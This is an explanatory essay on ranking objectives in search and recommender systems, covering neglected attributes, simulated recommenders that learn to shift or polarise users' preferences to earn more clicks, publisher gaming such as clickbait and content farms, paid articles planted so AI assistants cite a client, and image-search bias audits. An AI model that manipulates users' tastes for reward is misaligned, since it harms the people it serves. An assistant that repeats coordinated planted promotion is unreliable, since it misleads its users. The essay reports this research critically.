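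But watch time also rewards things that clicks did not. A two-minute video on fixing a dripping tap can add at most two minutes of watch time per viewer. The same instructions spread over ten minutes, with the crucial step at the end, could add five times as much. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give another example in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*: a recommender that draws people into a long video series, which they finish because of the time they have already put in. These examples show that the new objective would have rewarded such things, but not how often YouTube's system did them.

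Time spent on one video is only a slightly broader objective than a click. Time spent over a whole evening or month is much broader, because a recommendation can also raise it by affecting what the person does next. A system with that objective can do harm by neglecting something that watch time doesn't measure, or by changing the people who watch.

### What an incomplete objective sacrifices

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about neglect. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and the system's objective counts only some of them. They assume that:

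- the person always prefers more of each attribute to less;
- the attributes compete for limited resources;
- each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall;
- the system keeps going until it has raised its objective as far as possible.

Write $U(s)$ for the value that the person gets from a state of the world $s$, and $C(s)\le 0$ for the resource limit. The theorem concerns the set of states that are both possible and worth at least $u$:

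$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\}$$

Suppose this set is closed and bounded for every $u$, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or bad. Then optimizing any incomplete objective eventually lowers the person's value to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, as long as some attribute the objective leaves out can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that without this condition, the loss is not guaranteed for every incomplete objective.

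For example, suppose a search engine has 10 units of effort to divide between the relevance and the accuracy of its results. The true value of the results is $\ln(\text{relevance}) + \ln(\text{accuracy})$, but the objective rewards only relevance. Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of either helps less than the one before, and having almost none of either is disastrous.

| Relevance | Accuracy | True value |
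|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the engine starts with too little relevance, the incomplete objective helps until the even split and does harm after it. The last step in the table raises relevance by less than 1% and cuts accuracy by 90%, but it still counts as an improvement under the objective. A company that checked the results only during the early gains would conclude that the objective was good.

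Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best result is 5 units of each, which totals 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality ends up with about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, which totals about 14.1. The loss is much milder than in the search example because, in a sum, extra revenue can partly make up for lost well-being.

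### Where breadth comes in

The theorem applies to narrow objectives as well as broad ones. A click on one result leaves out accuracy, just as total engagement does. But the breadth of the objective affects how far the neglected attributes can fall.

A ranker that can only reorder ten pages can't make the top result less accurate than the worst of those pages. If that floor is 3 units of accuracy in the search example, the true value ends at 3.04, a little below the best possible 3.22. A system that could also rewrite headlines or change what publishers produce would have a much lower floor. With the same coverage, a broader objective can therefore do more damage if the system controls enough to use the extra means.

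The other assumptions can fail too. Relevance and accuracy don't always compete, since testing a recipe may improve both. Spare resources may let one attribute rise without another falling. A company can also stop or change the objective well before the system reaches the extreme.

It also matters whose values the objective leaves out. In a second version of Korinek and Balwit's polarisation example, the developer learns what the recommender is doing but carries on. Because the harm falls on other people, better measurement would not be enough, and someone would also have to give the developer a reason to act on the results.

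### Freezing attributes and updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing anything that its objective doesn't count. Suppose the search engine starts with 2 units of relevance, 4 of accuracy and 4 unused. If accuracy has to stay at 4, the system can raise relevance to 6, which increases the true value from 2.08 to 3.18. Under this rule, every gain in the objective is also a gain in true value. But the designers have to protect attributes that they may not have listed or may not know how to measure.

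The other remedy is to update the objective regularly. With 2 units of relevance and 8 of accuracy, a little more relevance is worth four times as much as the same amount of accuracy, so the designers reward relevance. Once the two are about equal, they stop or change the objective. Google did something similar when it gave trustworthiness more weight after the reports about Holocaust denial.

In the model, updating the goal works only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it. The system must also not waste resources, because if it could destroy a great deal of accuracy for a tiny gain in relevance, the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

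Combining the two remedies can produce the best possible result. At each review, the designers reward two attributes, the one they would most like more of and the one they could most easily give up, and freeze the rest. To choose them, the designers must know how much every attribute is worth at the time, and with that knowledge they would have had little need for an incomplete objective.

### Making people easier to predict

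Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat people's values as fixed, but a recommender may be able to change them. If engineers judge it by how well it predicts clicks, it can improve by learning more about its users, or by changing who its users are and what they like until they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the second possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They note that such changes can be good, as when an effective collision alarm makes collisions rarer and so changes its own data.

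Their main finding is that changing the training method can lead a system to exploit such effects even though its objective stays the same. They tested this with a simple game in which one action loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program trained to maximize only its score in the current round should avoid that action, and programs trained in the ordinary way nearly always avoided it.

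The researchers then trained many copies at once and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the programs often learned to take the action that lowered their score in the current round but raised it in the next. Copies that had taken this action scored better when they were compared, so they survived, even though each copy's own training gave no weight to later rounds. Q-learning, a common learning method, sometimes had the same problem without this selection. In three of five runs, it kept choosing that action 80 to 90% of the time.

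A short horizon in the training formula therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Search and social media companies also use live experiments to choose between versions of their systems. If the experiments last long enough for users to change, the companies could end up choosing versions that change users in profitable ways, even if each version learns only from the next click. This extrapolates from a very small game, and Krueger and colleagues did not test it on a real platform.

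In a simulated news recommender, showing a type of user an article on a topic always increased that type's interest in the topic, and how often users came back depended on how much the top article interested them. Selecting among copies of the recommender made it more accurate, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so the less accurate ones apparently couldn't exploit the effect.

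Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from the effects of its own earlier actions. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### A simulated recommender that polarises

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examine a strategy that lowers a recommender's immediate reward. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change people's preferences.

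Their simulated recommender shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Research on social media suggests that seeing opposing views can increase polarisation. The simulation includes a much simplified version of this effect, in which partisan users become more likely to click articles from their own side after seeing one from the other.

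The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each choice eventually brings. For left-wing users, it learned what they liked in roughly the first quarter of the session. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, before switching to left-wing ones for the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It showed mostly centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it couldn't polarise.

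Some made-up numbers show how this can increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing article shown to the left-wing user loses about 0.3 expected clicks, and showing eight of them raises the chance of a click on a left-wing article from 40% to 60%. The eight articles lose 2.4 clicks, but 15 left-wing articles shown later bring in 3 extra. If the system's objective counted only the next click, showing the right-wing articles would just lower its score.

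The advantage was small even in the simulation. A simple rule that tried sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one got about as many clicks. Still, when Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, the recommender kept learning the polarising strategy. Their result shows that a system can find such a strategy when one exists and sessions are short. On a real platform, with millions of items and users who change for many other reasons, the effect would be much harder to detect and exploit.

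### Comparing short and long horizons

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares recommenders that plan over different lengths of time. The simulated users gradually adopt tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy. Some tastes make users' choices more predictable, so a recommender can get more engagement from users who have them.

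The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three standards: their tastes at the time, which engagement measures; the tastes they started with; and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which the researchers call natural shifts.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
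| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long horizon raised engagement by 31%, but the items had negative value by both of the other standards. The short-horizon recommender pushed tastes less strongly in the same direction, so shortening the horizon reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

The third recommender's objective included all three standards, so it did much better on the two that the others had ignored. Its engagement was about 30% lower than that of the unpenalised long-horizon version. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising would be unlikely to agree.

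A real company can't observe users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from simulated click logs. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon one, giving it a total of 8.91 across the three standards when the true total was 6.33.

All three papers' results on influence come from simulations in which the researchers decided how recommendations change people. Carroll and colleagues also designed theirs so that a long-horizon recommender could gain from changing users' tastes, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. The simulations show that the mechanism is possible, but not how common or strong it is on real platforms.

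### Which changes in taste are harmful

Even a complete record of people's tastes wouldn't settle which changes were bad. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) expresses the difficulty formally by giving each set of tastes $\theta$ its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event $e$ can have two values:

$$R_\theta(e) \neq R_{\theta'}(e)$$

Suppose someone values a gossip video at 1 and a documentary at 5, but after a month of watching gossip values them at 9 and 2. The month was mostly wasted if judged by the original tastes, but a great success if judged by the new ones. An objective that measures engagement as it happens scores later viewing by the new tastes, so a system that optimizes over a long period can score higher by producing them. The paper argues that existing methods for aligning AI with human preferences may reward questionable influence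 in this way.

Judging a recommender by people's original tastes would avoid this, but would also penalize one that helped someone discover opera. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that a system relying on an old model of a person's tastes will serve them badly if they become interested in politics on their own.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use a random recommender as a baseline, which allows tastes to change. But random recommendations influence people too, and a good recommendation may lead to a worthwhile interest that random ones never would. The researchers therefore treat a large departure from the baseline as a reason to investigate, without assuming harm.

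Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the system's incentive to change people without rewarding it for keeping them the same, because they think good arguments and evidence should change people's minds. This approach also means designers don't have to agree on which tastes are good. The system can still do harm, though, because it can change people by accident.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues find similar disagreement about the word "manipulation". Some definitions require influence to be covert, but few people understand how any recommender works, so nearly all recommenders might count as manipulative. Other definitions require harm, so hidden influence with good results would not count. For instance, changing the default on an organ donor form can increase registrations because people tend to leave the default alone. Some regard this as a helpful nudge, while others object that it bypasses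 people's judgement.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

Field evidence on this is scarce. Outsiders usually need a platform's permission to study its effects on users, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that companies rarely give it for research that could embarrass them. Google's studies of ads blindness, described earlier, show that what a company displays can change people's behaviour for months. But that change reduced clicks on advertisements, so the studies don't show a system benefiting from its influence.

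*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which the recommender responded to an intervention in a way its designers did not want. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos reminding viewers to go to bed. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform gave these videos a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. The boost stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

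Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. After the campaign ended, total use remained about 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

The researchers think the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to find out that they liked it. The reminders acted as forced exploration, and people's reactions gave the system new data that it used to change the rest of their feeds. Over the next eight weeks, games' share of recommendations was about 3.9% larger than in the control group, while the share of videos about books was 2.4% smaller. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment before the campaign.

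The platform assigned users at random, which gives good evidence that the campaign increased use. The evidence that retraining explains the increase is less direct, because the researchers infer the retraining from changes in people's feeds. The reminders may also have worked as advertisements for celebrity content or for the app. People did not watch more live streams, which are outside the short-video recommender, and this is evidence against a general rise in enthusiasm for the app. But they also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching within categories, but acknowledge that they can't completely rule out advertising effects.

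Another of their tests gives weaker support. They expected celebrity recommendations to change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to be statistically reliable.

The effect is also surprisingly large. Only 18.5% of the group with the boost received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Among people who saw one because of the campaign, a video that generally lasted less than 30 seconds increased late-night use by an estimated 93%. Another similar experiment would help show whether effects this large are typical.

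If the explanation is right, the system found tastes that people already had, so the result is not evidence that it manipulated their preferences. Some people may have liked the better recommendations and others may have lost sleep, but the study didn't measure satisfaction or sleep.

The platform ranked videos by users' predicted reactions, including viewing time, likes and shares, weighted to reflect its business goals. These are fairly narrow measures, and a ranker trained on clicks alone might have learned much the same from the reminders. The more obvious fault was that the ranking formula gave no weight to sleep, which the campaign was meant to protect.

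## Checking how publishers change their content

The rankers described so far select from existing pages, videos or products. But a ranking also affects what people make next, because publishers notice what ranks highly and produce more of it. Once a ranker rewards a sign of quality, publishers have a reason to add that sign even to content that lacks the quality.

Publishers who change their content to rank higher sometimes do no harm. According to the notes of Pandu Nayak's call with Google's lawyers, which the Justice Department published as a court exhibit, Google told website developers that it would favour mobile-friendly sites in searches from phones. A developer who wanted a higher place then had to build a site that worked on a phone, which was what users needed. Changes can do harm when a signal is easier to produce than the quality it is supposed to indicate. A publisher can then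 reword a page, mass-produce pages that fit the signal, or fake users' reactions.

### Headlines chosen by clicks

Rewording takes the least effort of these changes. Clickbait is a title or picture that attracts clicks by exaggerating a story or withholding its point. Some of the best evidence on what wording attracts clicks comes from Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that grew very quickly by promoting stories on social media. Its editors often had to write 25 headlines for one story. They picked the most promising, showed them to visitors at random, and compared the click-through rates.

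Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 22,743 of these experiments. They kept the 12,448 that compared different headlines, which included 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. The average click-through rate was 1.39%. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so if about 1,390 of 100,000 people click a headline, one more negative word would bring that to about 1,422.

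That effect of one word is small, but a publisher can gain much more by testing whole headlines. In one experiment, the best headline for a story got a click rate of 0.92% and the worst got 0.21%. Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones, so years of testing did not make them uniformly gloomy.

As Robertson and colleagues had predicted, words of sadness raised clicks and words of joy lowered them. Words of fear unexpectedly lowered clicks, and words of anger had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that anger and fear may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing, unlike clicking, is public. Clicks declined over Upworthy's history, perhaps because readers got used to the style.

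Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the archive, reports that Upworthy probably failed to randomise 22% of the tests properly. The *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* puts the number at 7,004. The likely cause was a cache that showed everyone the same headline for a while before switching to the next. Robertson's team repeated the analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* compared 24,333 pairs of similar headlines and also found that negative words raised clicks. Those results also barely changed when the faulty tests were removed.

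Clicks were clearly the cause here, because Upworthy used them to choose its headlines. The objective was also very narrow, since it was only a click on one headline for one story. A narrow objective can therefore reward publishers for changing their content. However, a negative headline isn't necessarily misleading, and the experiments did not measure whether readers were glad they had clicked.

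A misleading title usually gets many clicks followed by short visits. Platforms respond by counting what happens after the click, as YouTube did when it turned to watch time, or by targeting the wording. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists a December 2017 Facebook change against "engagement bait", posts that press people to like, share or comment.

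### When every creator can use tricks

A publisher who avoids clickbait may lose readers to one who doesn't. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, use game theory to work out where this competition leads. In their model, each creator makes one item and decides how much quality $q$ to put into it and how many tricks $g$, such as a sensational title. Both raise engagement, but quality makes the item better for users and tricks make it worse. In a simple version where tricks cost nothing,

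$$\text{engagement} = q + g \qquad \text{value to user} = 1 + q - g \qquad \text{cost to creator} = q$$

The 1 is the value to the user of an item that took no effort to make. The platform leaves out items with a value below zero, because the user would refuse them, and shows the remaining item with the highest engagement. The creator of that item earns 1.

Suppose one of two creators has made an item with a quality of 0.5. That creator can add up to 1.5 units of tricks before the user leaves. Adding all 1.5 raises engagement from 0.5 to 2 and lowers the user's value from 1.5 to 0. A creator who added fewer tricks would lose to one who added the maximum, so both add as many as users will tolerate.

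They can then compete only on quality, and no fixed level is stable. If one creator settles on 0.5, the other can win with 0.51. Each keeps raising quality to beat the other until winning is barely worth the effort, and then one of them would do better to make no effort. In equilibrium, where neither creator can gain by changing only their own plan, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1. The better of the two picks averages 0.67.

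| How the platform chooses | Quality of item shown | Tricks | Engagement | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

If the platform chooses at random, neither quality nor tricks improve a creator's chances, so creators bother with neither and the user gets 1. Ranking by engagement produces much better items, but the tricks cancel out all of the items' value. Ranking by quality would be best for users, but platforms can seldom observe quality directly.

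Random choice does better here only because an item that took no effort is still worth something. A friend's holiday photo may be, but a web page that took no effort is often useless. If the 1 in the formula were zero or less, engagement ranking and random choice would both leave users with nothing. The result also assumes that all users tolerate tricks equally. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two kinds of users where engagement ranking does better than random choice, and others where it does worse.

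When users differ widely in their tolerance for tricks, engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than quality ranking. Each creator aims at users with a particular tolerance, competes for a smaller audience, and so puts less into quality.

Quality can fall when tricks take more effort. If a unit of tricks takes half as much effort as a unit of quality, the average quality of the item shown in the two-creator example falls from 0.67 to about 0.14, because the creators have to put effort into tricks instead of quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality falls whenever users have the same tolerance. They suggest that a platform could improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, since this would make tricks easier. But users may not benefit. In the example, their average benefit is about 0.08 when tricks take effort and zero when they take none, because the better items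 come with enough extra tricks to cancel the improvement.

The model also predicts that better items will contain more tricks. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, measuring tricks by how angry a tweet's author seemed and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the correlation may only mean that angry tweets get more likes.

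### Articles at 50 cents each

A publisher can go further than rewording and produce pages only so that people will find them in search results. In a 2025 call, Hyung-Jin Kim told Google's lawyers about content farms that paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. According to the notes of that call, which the Justice Department also published, the farms were a huge problem for Google, and Kim started the company's page quality team in response about 17 years before the call.

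According to Nayak, the farms worked because Google judged a page partly by how many other pages linked to it. Advertisers built these large sites of useless content to appear in the results, attract visitors and show them advertisements. Neither engineer mentioned clicks as a cause, though the farms needed people to click on their results.

A low price per article makes this profitable even with few readers. Suppose a page earns half a cent in advertising per visit. An article that cost 50 cents breaks even after 100 visits. If a language model writes one for a tenth of a cent, it makes a profit on the first visit. Kim said that people still complain about quality and that AI is making it worse, but the notes contain no figures.

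A single cheaply produced article can look much like any other short article, so the pattern is easier to see across a whole site. Google's quality score mostly describes the site, so publishing another thousand poor pages shouldn't help. In 2011, Google announced the Panda update, aimed at low-quality sites. *The enshittification of online search* (2025) calls it the company's first major publicly announced search update.

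*Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) describes link schemes, which use fake or purchased links, as probably the most common prohibited way of gaining rank. It also cites a study in which at least 58% of more than 250,000 search results showed signs of optimisation for search engines. Search engines allow a good deal of optimisation and even explain how to do it, so this figure is not a measure of spam.

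### Clicks without readers

Clickbait and content farms get their clicks from people, but someone can also corrupt the feedback directly by buying clicks or having a program make them. Nayak called clicks "easily manipulated", but there is little public evidence of how often this happens in search.

Fake clicks would matter most where real ones are scarce. A few dozen make no difference to a query that millions of people type, but they could outnumber the real clicks on a query that gets only 30 clicks a year. Inverse propensity weighting, which corrects for position bias, can make the problem worse because it gives more weight to all clicks on rarely seen pages, including fake ones. Capping the weights, known as clipping, limits this effect.

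Real searchers scroll, reword their queries and return to the results from bad pages, and they do so at different times and from different places. Clicks that arrive in bursts or without any of this other behaviour look suspicious, and a search engine can discard them. Google also applies flattened curves to its signals, which limits how much a page can gain from extra clicks, real or fake.

### Facebook's points for comments and shares

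Facebook's 2018 News Feed change is a well-documented case in which publishers told a platform that they had adapted to a new ranking signal. That January, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. The stated reason was users' well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes internal documents showing that the company was also worried because people were commenting and posting less.

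Facebook measured its success in points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a share without text 5, and a significant comment or a share with text 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Without those adjustments, a post with 300 likes scores 300. A post with 50 likes, 20 emoji reactions and 10 significant comments scores 450, although it drew far fewer responses. An angry emoji was initially worth as much as any other emoji.

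The change did some of what Facebook wanted. Comments declined more slowly, and in most tests more people used Facebook each day, though they spent less time on it. But many users who answered surveys that summer said their feeds had become worse.

Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook in an email that the new ranking rewarded divisive material and that staff felt pressure to make bad content. One BuzzFeed post, about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

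These accounts come from interested parties. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame Facebook for its own attacks. An independent analysis of Polish parties' posts, described in a *Washington Post* report (Stars and Stripes, 2021), supports only part of the party's account. Negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018. But Civic Platform, one of the two main parties, had turned more negative in 2015, after losing an election, and its rival Law and Justice became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and Facebook's report did not name the party that had changed its posts, so the party's claim may still be true.

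UPI (2022) reported a study which found that in 2019, after the change, people shared local Republican parties' posts twice as much as local Democratic parties' posts, although the Democrats posted more. This finding also doesn't show whether either party had altered its posts to get more shares.

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, looked at what publishers posted over a longer period. They sampled the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed and used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without the change. In the first year, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than the model predicted. This is again a relative change, equivalent to a rise from 18% to about 21%. The number of political posts barely changed, so the share must have risen because there were fewer posts about other things.

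Zaman and colleagues suggest that the new ranking filtered out non-political posts that got little engagement. But they measured what pages published and did not see anyone's feed. Some publishers of non-political material may instead have posted less once Facebook sent them fewer readers. Because Facebook introduced its changes gradually and elections took place in the meantime, the researchers treat their estimates only as evidence of the effect's direction. The effect on news publishers also varied widely. In most cases the Reuters Institute studied, it was far from the catastrophe some commentators had predicted.

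Comments and shares are the most likely cause of whatever shift occurred, because the new formula rewarded them so heavily. Links to a page had no obvious effect. BuzzFeed's reason to adapt was advertising income, while the political parties' reason was to gain an audience.

Facebook later changed some of the weights. In spring 2020, it began giving posts about politics and health less credit for being likely to spread through long chains of shares. The change had reduced false content in early tests, but according to documents that Hagey and Horwitz saw, Zuckerberg did not want to extend it if that meant a material loss of the interactions Facebook was trying to increase. By October 2020, Facebook had reduced the weight of the angry emoji to zero.

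Different incentives can also improve what publishers post. Facebook changed its feed in December 2013 and August 2014 to show more high-quality news, which gave publishers a larger share of the audience for substantive posts. Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, studied how German newspapers responded and found that each newspaper's posts came to represent a wider range of political viewpoints.

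### Spam in search results over time

If publishers keep adapting, a ranking update may improve results only for a while. Measuring this takes repeated searches over months or years, which few researchers have done. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) compared Google's results for the same queries in October 2023 and March 2024. On average, only 35.7% of the pages returned for a query in October were still there in March. Google completed three broad updates and two spam updates during the study, but the average quality of the websites in the results did not change much. New pages may have replaced the ones Google demoted, or the updates may have affected only a few of the queries, but the averages don't show which.

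Some kinds of spam fall sharply on one search engine and persist on another. Spammers exploit reputable websites to get texts advertising things such as illegal gambling into search results. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) counted these texts. On Google, the count fell from 6.9 million in November 2022 to 5.1 million a year later, while the number of distinct contact details in them rose from about 20,000 to 32,000. On Bing, the count fell from 458,710 to 672. The spammers relied on the websites' good standing with the search engines and made their money from customers who got in touch, so neither clicks as a ranking signal nor advertising income explains this case.

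Google has continued to release spam updates, including one in August and one in September 2026, according to *User First Intelligence* (2026).

### Articles written for AI assistants

Many people now get answers from AI assistants that search the web, read some pages and write a summary, which gives publishers a new target. Companies sell generative engine optimization, a service meant to get a client's name into these answers.

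In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one of these operations in China. They paid a vendor to publish two articles about a made-up company, then used the accounts that posted them to find others promoting the same clients. This led them to 3,755 accounts on three platforms. They analysed 1,985 of these accounts and identified 466,357 articles as paid promotion, mostly by inferring it from titles and posting patterns. Most of the promotion they could classify was for ordinary goods such as cosmetics and health products.

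The accounts had almost no audience. On Bilibili, the video platform where the investigation began, half had nine followers or fewer. Their articles increasingly took the form of ranked lists with titles worded like a shopper's question, such as which brand of liver tablets is best. On Bilibili, these recommendation articles grew from 16% of the promotions in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese AI assistants began to search the web.

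Tang and colleagues then put shoppers' questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages they could retrieve. Counting every page that named the client raises the figure to 20%, but some of those pages were genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, cited the network most, at 18% by the stricter count, mostly through a publishing platform that Baidu owns.

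One client was a bicycle brand. Accounts in the network had published 1,185 articles naming it, and many of them ranked manufacturers as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of three attempts. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

In a larger set of answers, the assistants named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time. The paper's abstract presents this as proof that the promotion works, but the researchers later acknowledge that they measured associations. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients without the articles. Clients that published more were no more likely to be named, and the assistants named clients in nearly every answer for some product categories and almost none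 for others. They also found unfavourable facts, such as a regulator's penalty against a stock-advice company, which they mentioned in 19 of 25 answers about that company.

This operation hardly needed clicks, links or advertising income, because clients paid for the articles, which only had to match a question and appear on a site that the assistant searched. The accounts had so few readers that a ranker that learned from readers' behaviour would have had little data to use.

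In March 2026, a Chinese television programme on consumer rights showed how a similar service had got assistants to recommend a product that didn't exist. Afterwards, the network's accounts changed their wording. The share of promotions on Bilibili with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as shoppers' questions became more common. The number of active accounts did not fall. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend looking for signs of coordination, such as copied titles or several accounts promoting the same client on the same day. They also recommend that assistants count a group of coordinated articles as a single source, however many accounts publish them.

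## Checking results for stereotypes

A ranking can mislead people even if nobody has tried to manipulate it and every item is genuine. If someone searches for pictures of engineers and gets 50 photographs of men, each may show a real engineer, but together they suggest that women don't do the job. Researchers can't detect this from a single result, so they use audits, in which they run many queries and measure who or what appears.

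### How an audit works

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) is an early and influential audit. The researchers took the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of occupations and removed those that were hard to search for, such as "tailor", which has a separate word for women. In July 2013, they downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of the 96 remaining terms, and three paid online workers labelled the gender of the people in each image.

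They then dropped the terms whose pictures made it hard to count the women and men in the job. Many of the pictures for "firefighter" were dark silhouettes, "dishwasher" mostly returned machines, and pictures of hairdressers usually included a client. For the remaining 45 occupations, they compared the share of women in the images with the share of women in the job.

Few people search for occupations, so an audit of occupations alone would miss most of the results users see for queries about people. For *Perceptions in Pixels*, Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) collected 54,070 different image queries from 643 US residents. After they removed queries with sexual results and those that named a person or a group, only 1,481 queries (about 3%) were about people. Fashion accounted for over 30% of these. The results leaned towards light-skinned and young people, and in 11 of the 15 most common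 categories the median age was below that of the US population.

### Choosing a baseline

Gleason and colleagues point out that a finding of bias requires a baseline that people can defend. The usual choices are equal shares, employment figures and public opinion.

Image searches for members of parliament show how much this choice matters. *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2026) reports Google image searches for the parliaments of 56 countries, run in August 2023 through local internet connections. In searches for lower or single chambers, women averaged 29.2% of the people shown.

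| Baseline | Women's share | Verdict on results with 29.2% women |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | Far too few women |
| Actual members of parliament, worldwide | 26.7% | About right, or slightly too many |

There were also errors in both directions, which the average doesn't show. Compared with the actual membership of 84 chambers, the results showed clearly too few women for 20 and clearly too many for 21. For the US Senate, the shortfall was 5.8 percentage points.

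Comparing results with public opinion or with employment figures would often lead to similar conclusions, at least in the United States, because people estimate the gender balance of jobs quite well. In a study by Kay and colleagues, the real figures accounted for about 72% of the variation in people's estimates.

### What audits of image search have found

Measured against actual employment, the gaps in Kay and colleagues' audit were mostly small. For a job where half the workers were women, they would expect about 45% of the images to show women. Nearly half of the occupations were within five percentage points of the real figure, according to the University of Washington (2015), but a few were far off. Women made up 27% of US chief executives but 11% of those pictured, and 56% of authors but 25% of those pictured. They were overrepresented among telemarketers, at 50% of the workers and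 64% of those pictured.

The researchers also found some evidence, though weaker, that the images exaggerated stereotypes, making male-dominated jobs look even more male. A model with exaggeration fitted only somewhat better than one without it (p = 0.06). Counting people also doesn't measure how the pictures portray them. For example, many of the women in the results for "construction worker" were models in skimpy costumes and hard hats.

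Later audits agree that search results show too few women, but not that they exaggerate the gender imbalance in jobs. *An Image of Society* (2021), which used workforce data from 2020, found 42% women in the results for a field that was 50% women, and too few people of colour. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) found too many men in the results for most jobs, and women tended to appear lower on the page. Yet HR Dive reports from the same study that one gender held at least 80% of the positions in 38% of the jobs, while only 21% of the image searches were that unbalanced. Google's results could therefore contain too few women and still make many jobs look more mixed than they were.

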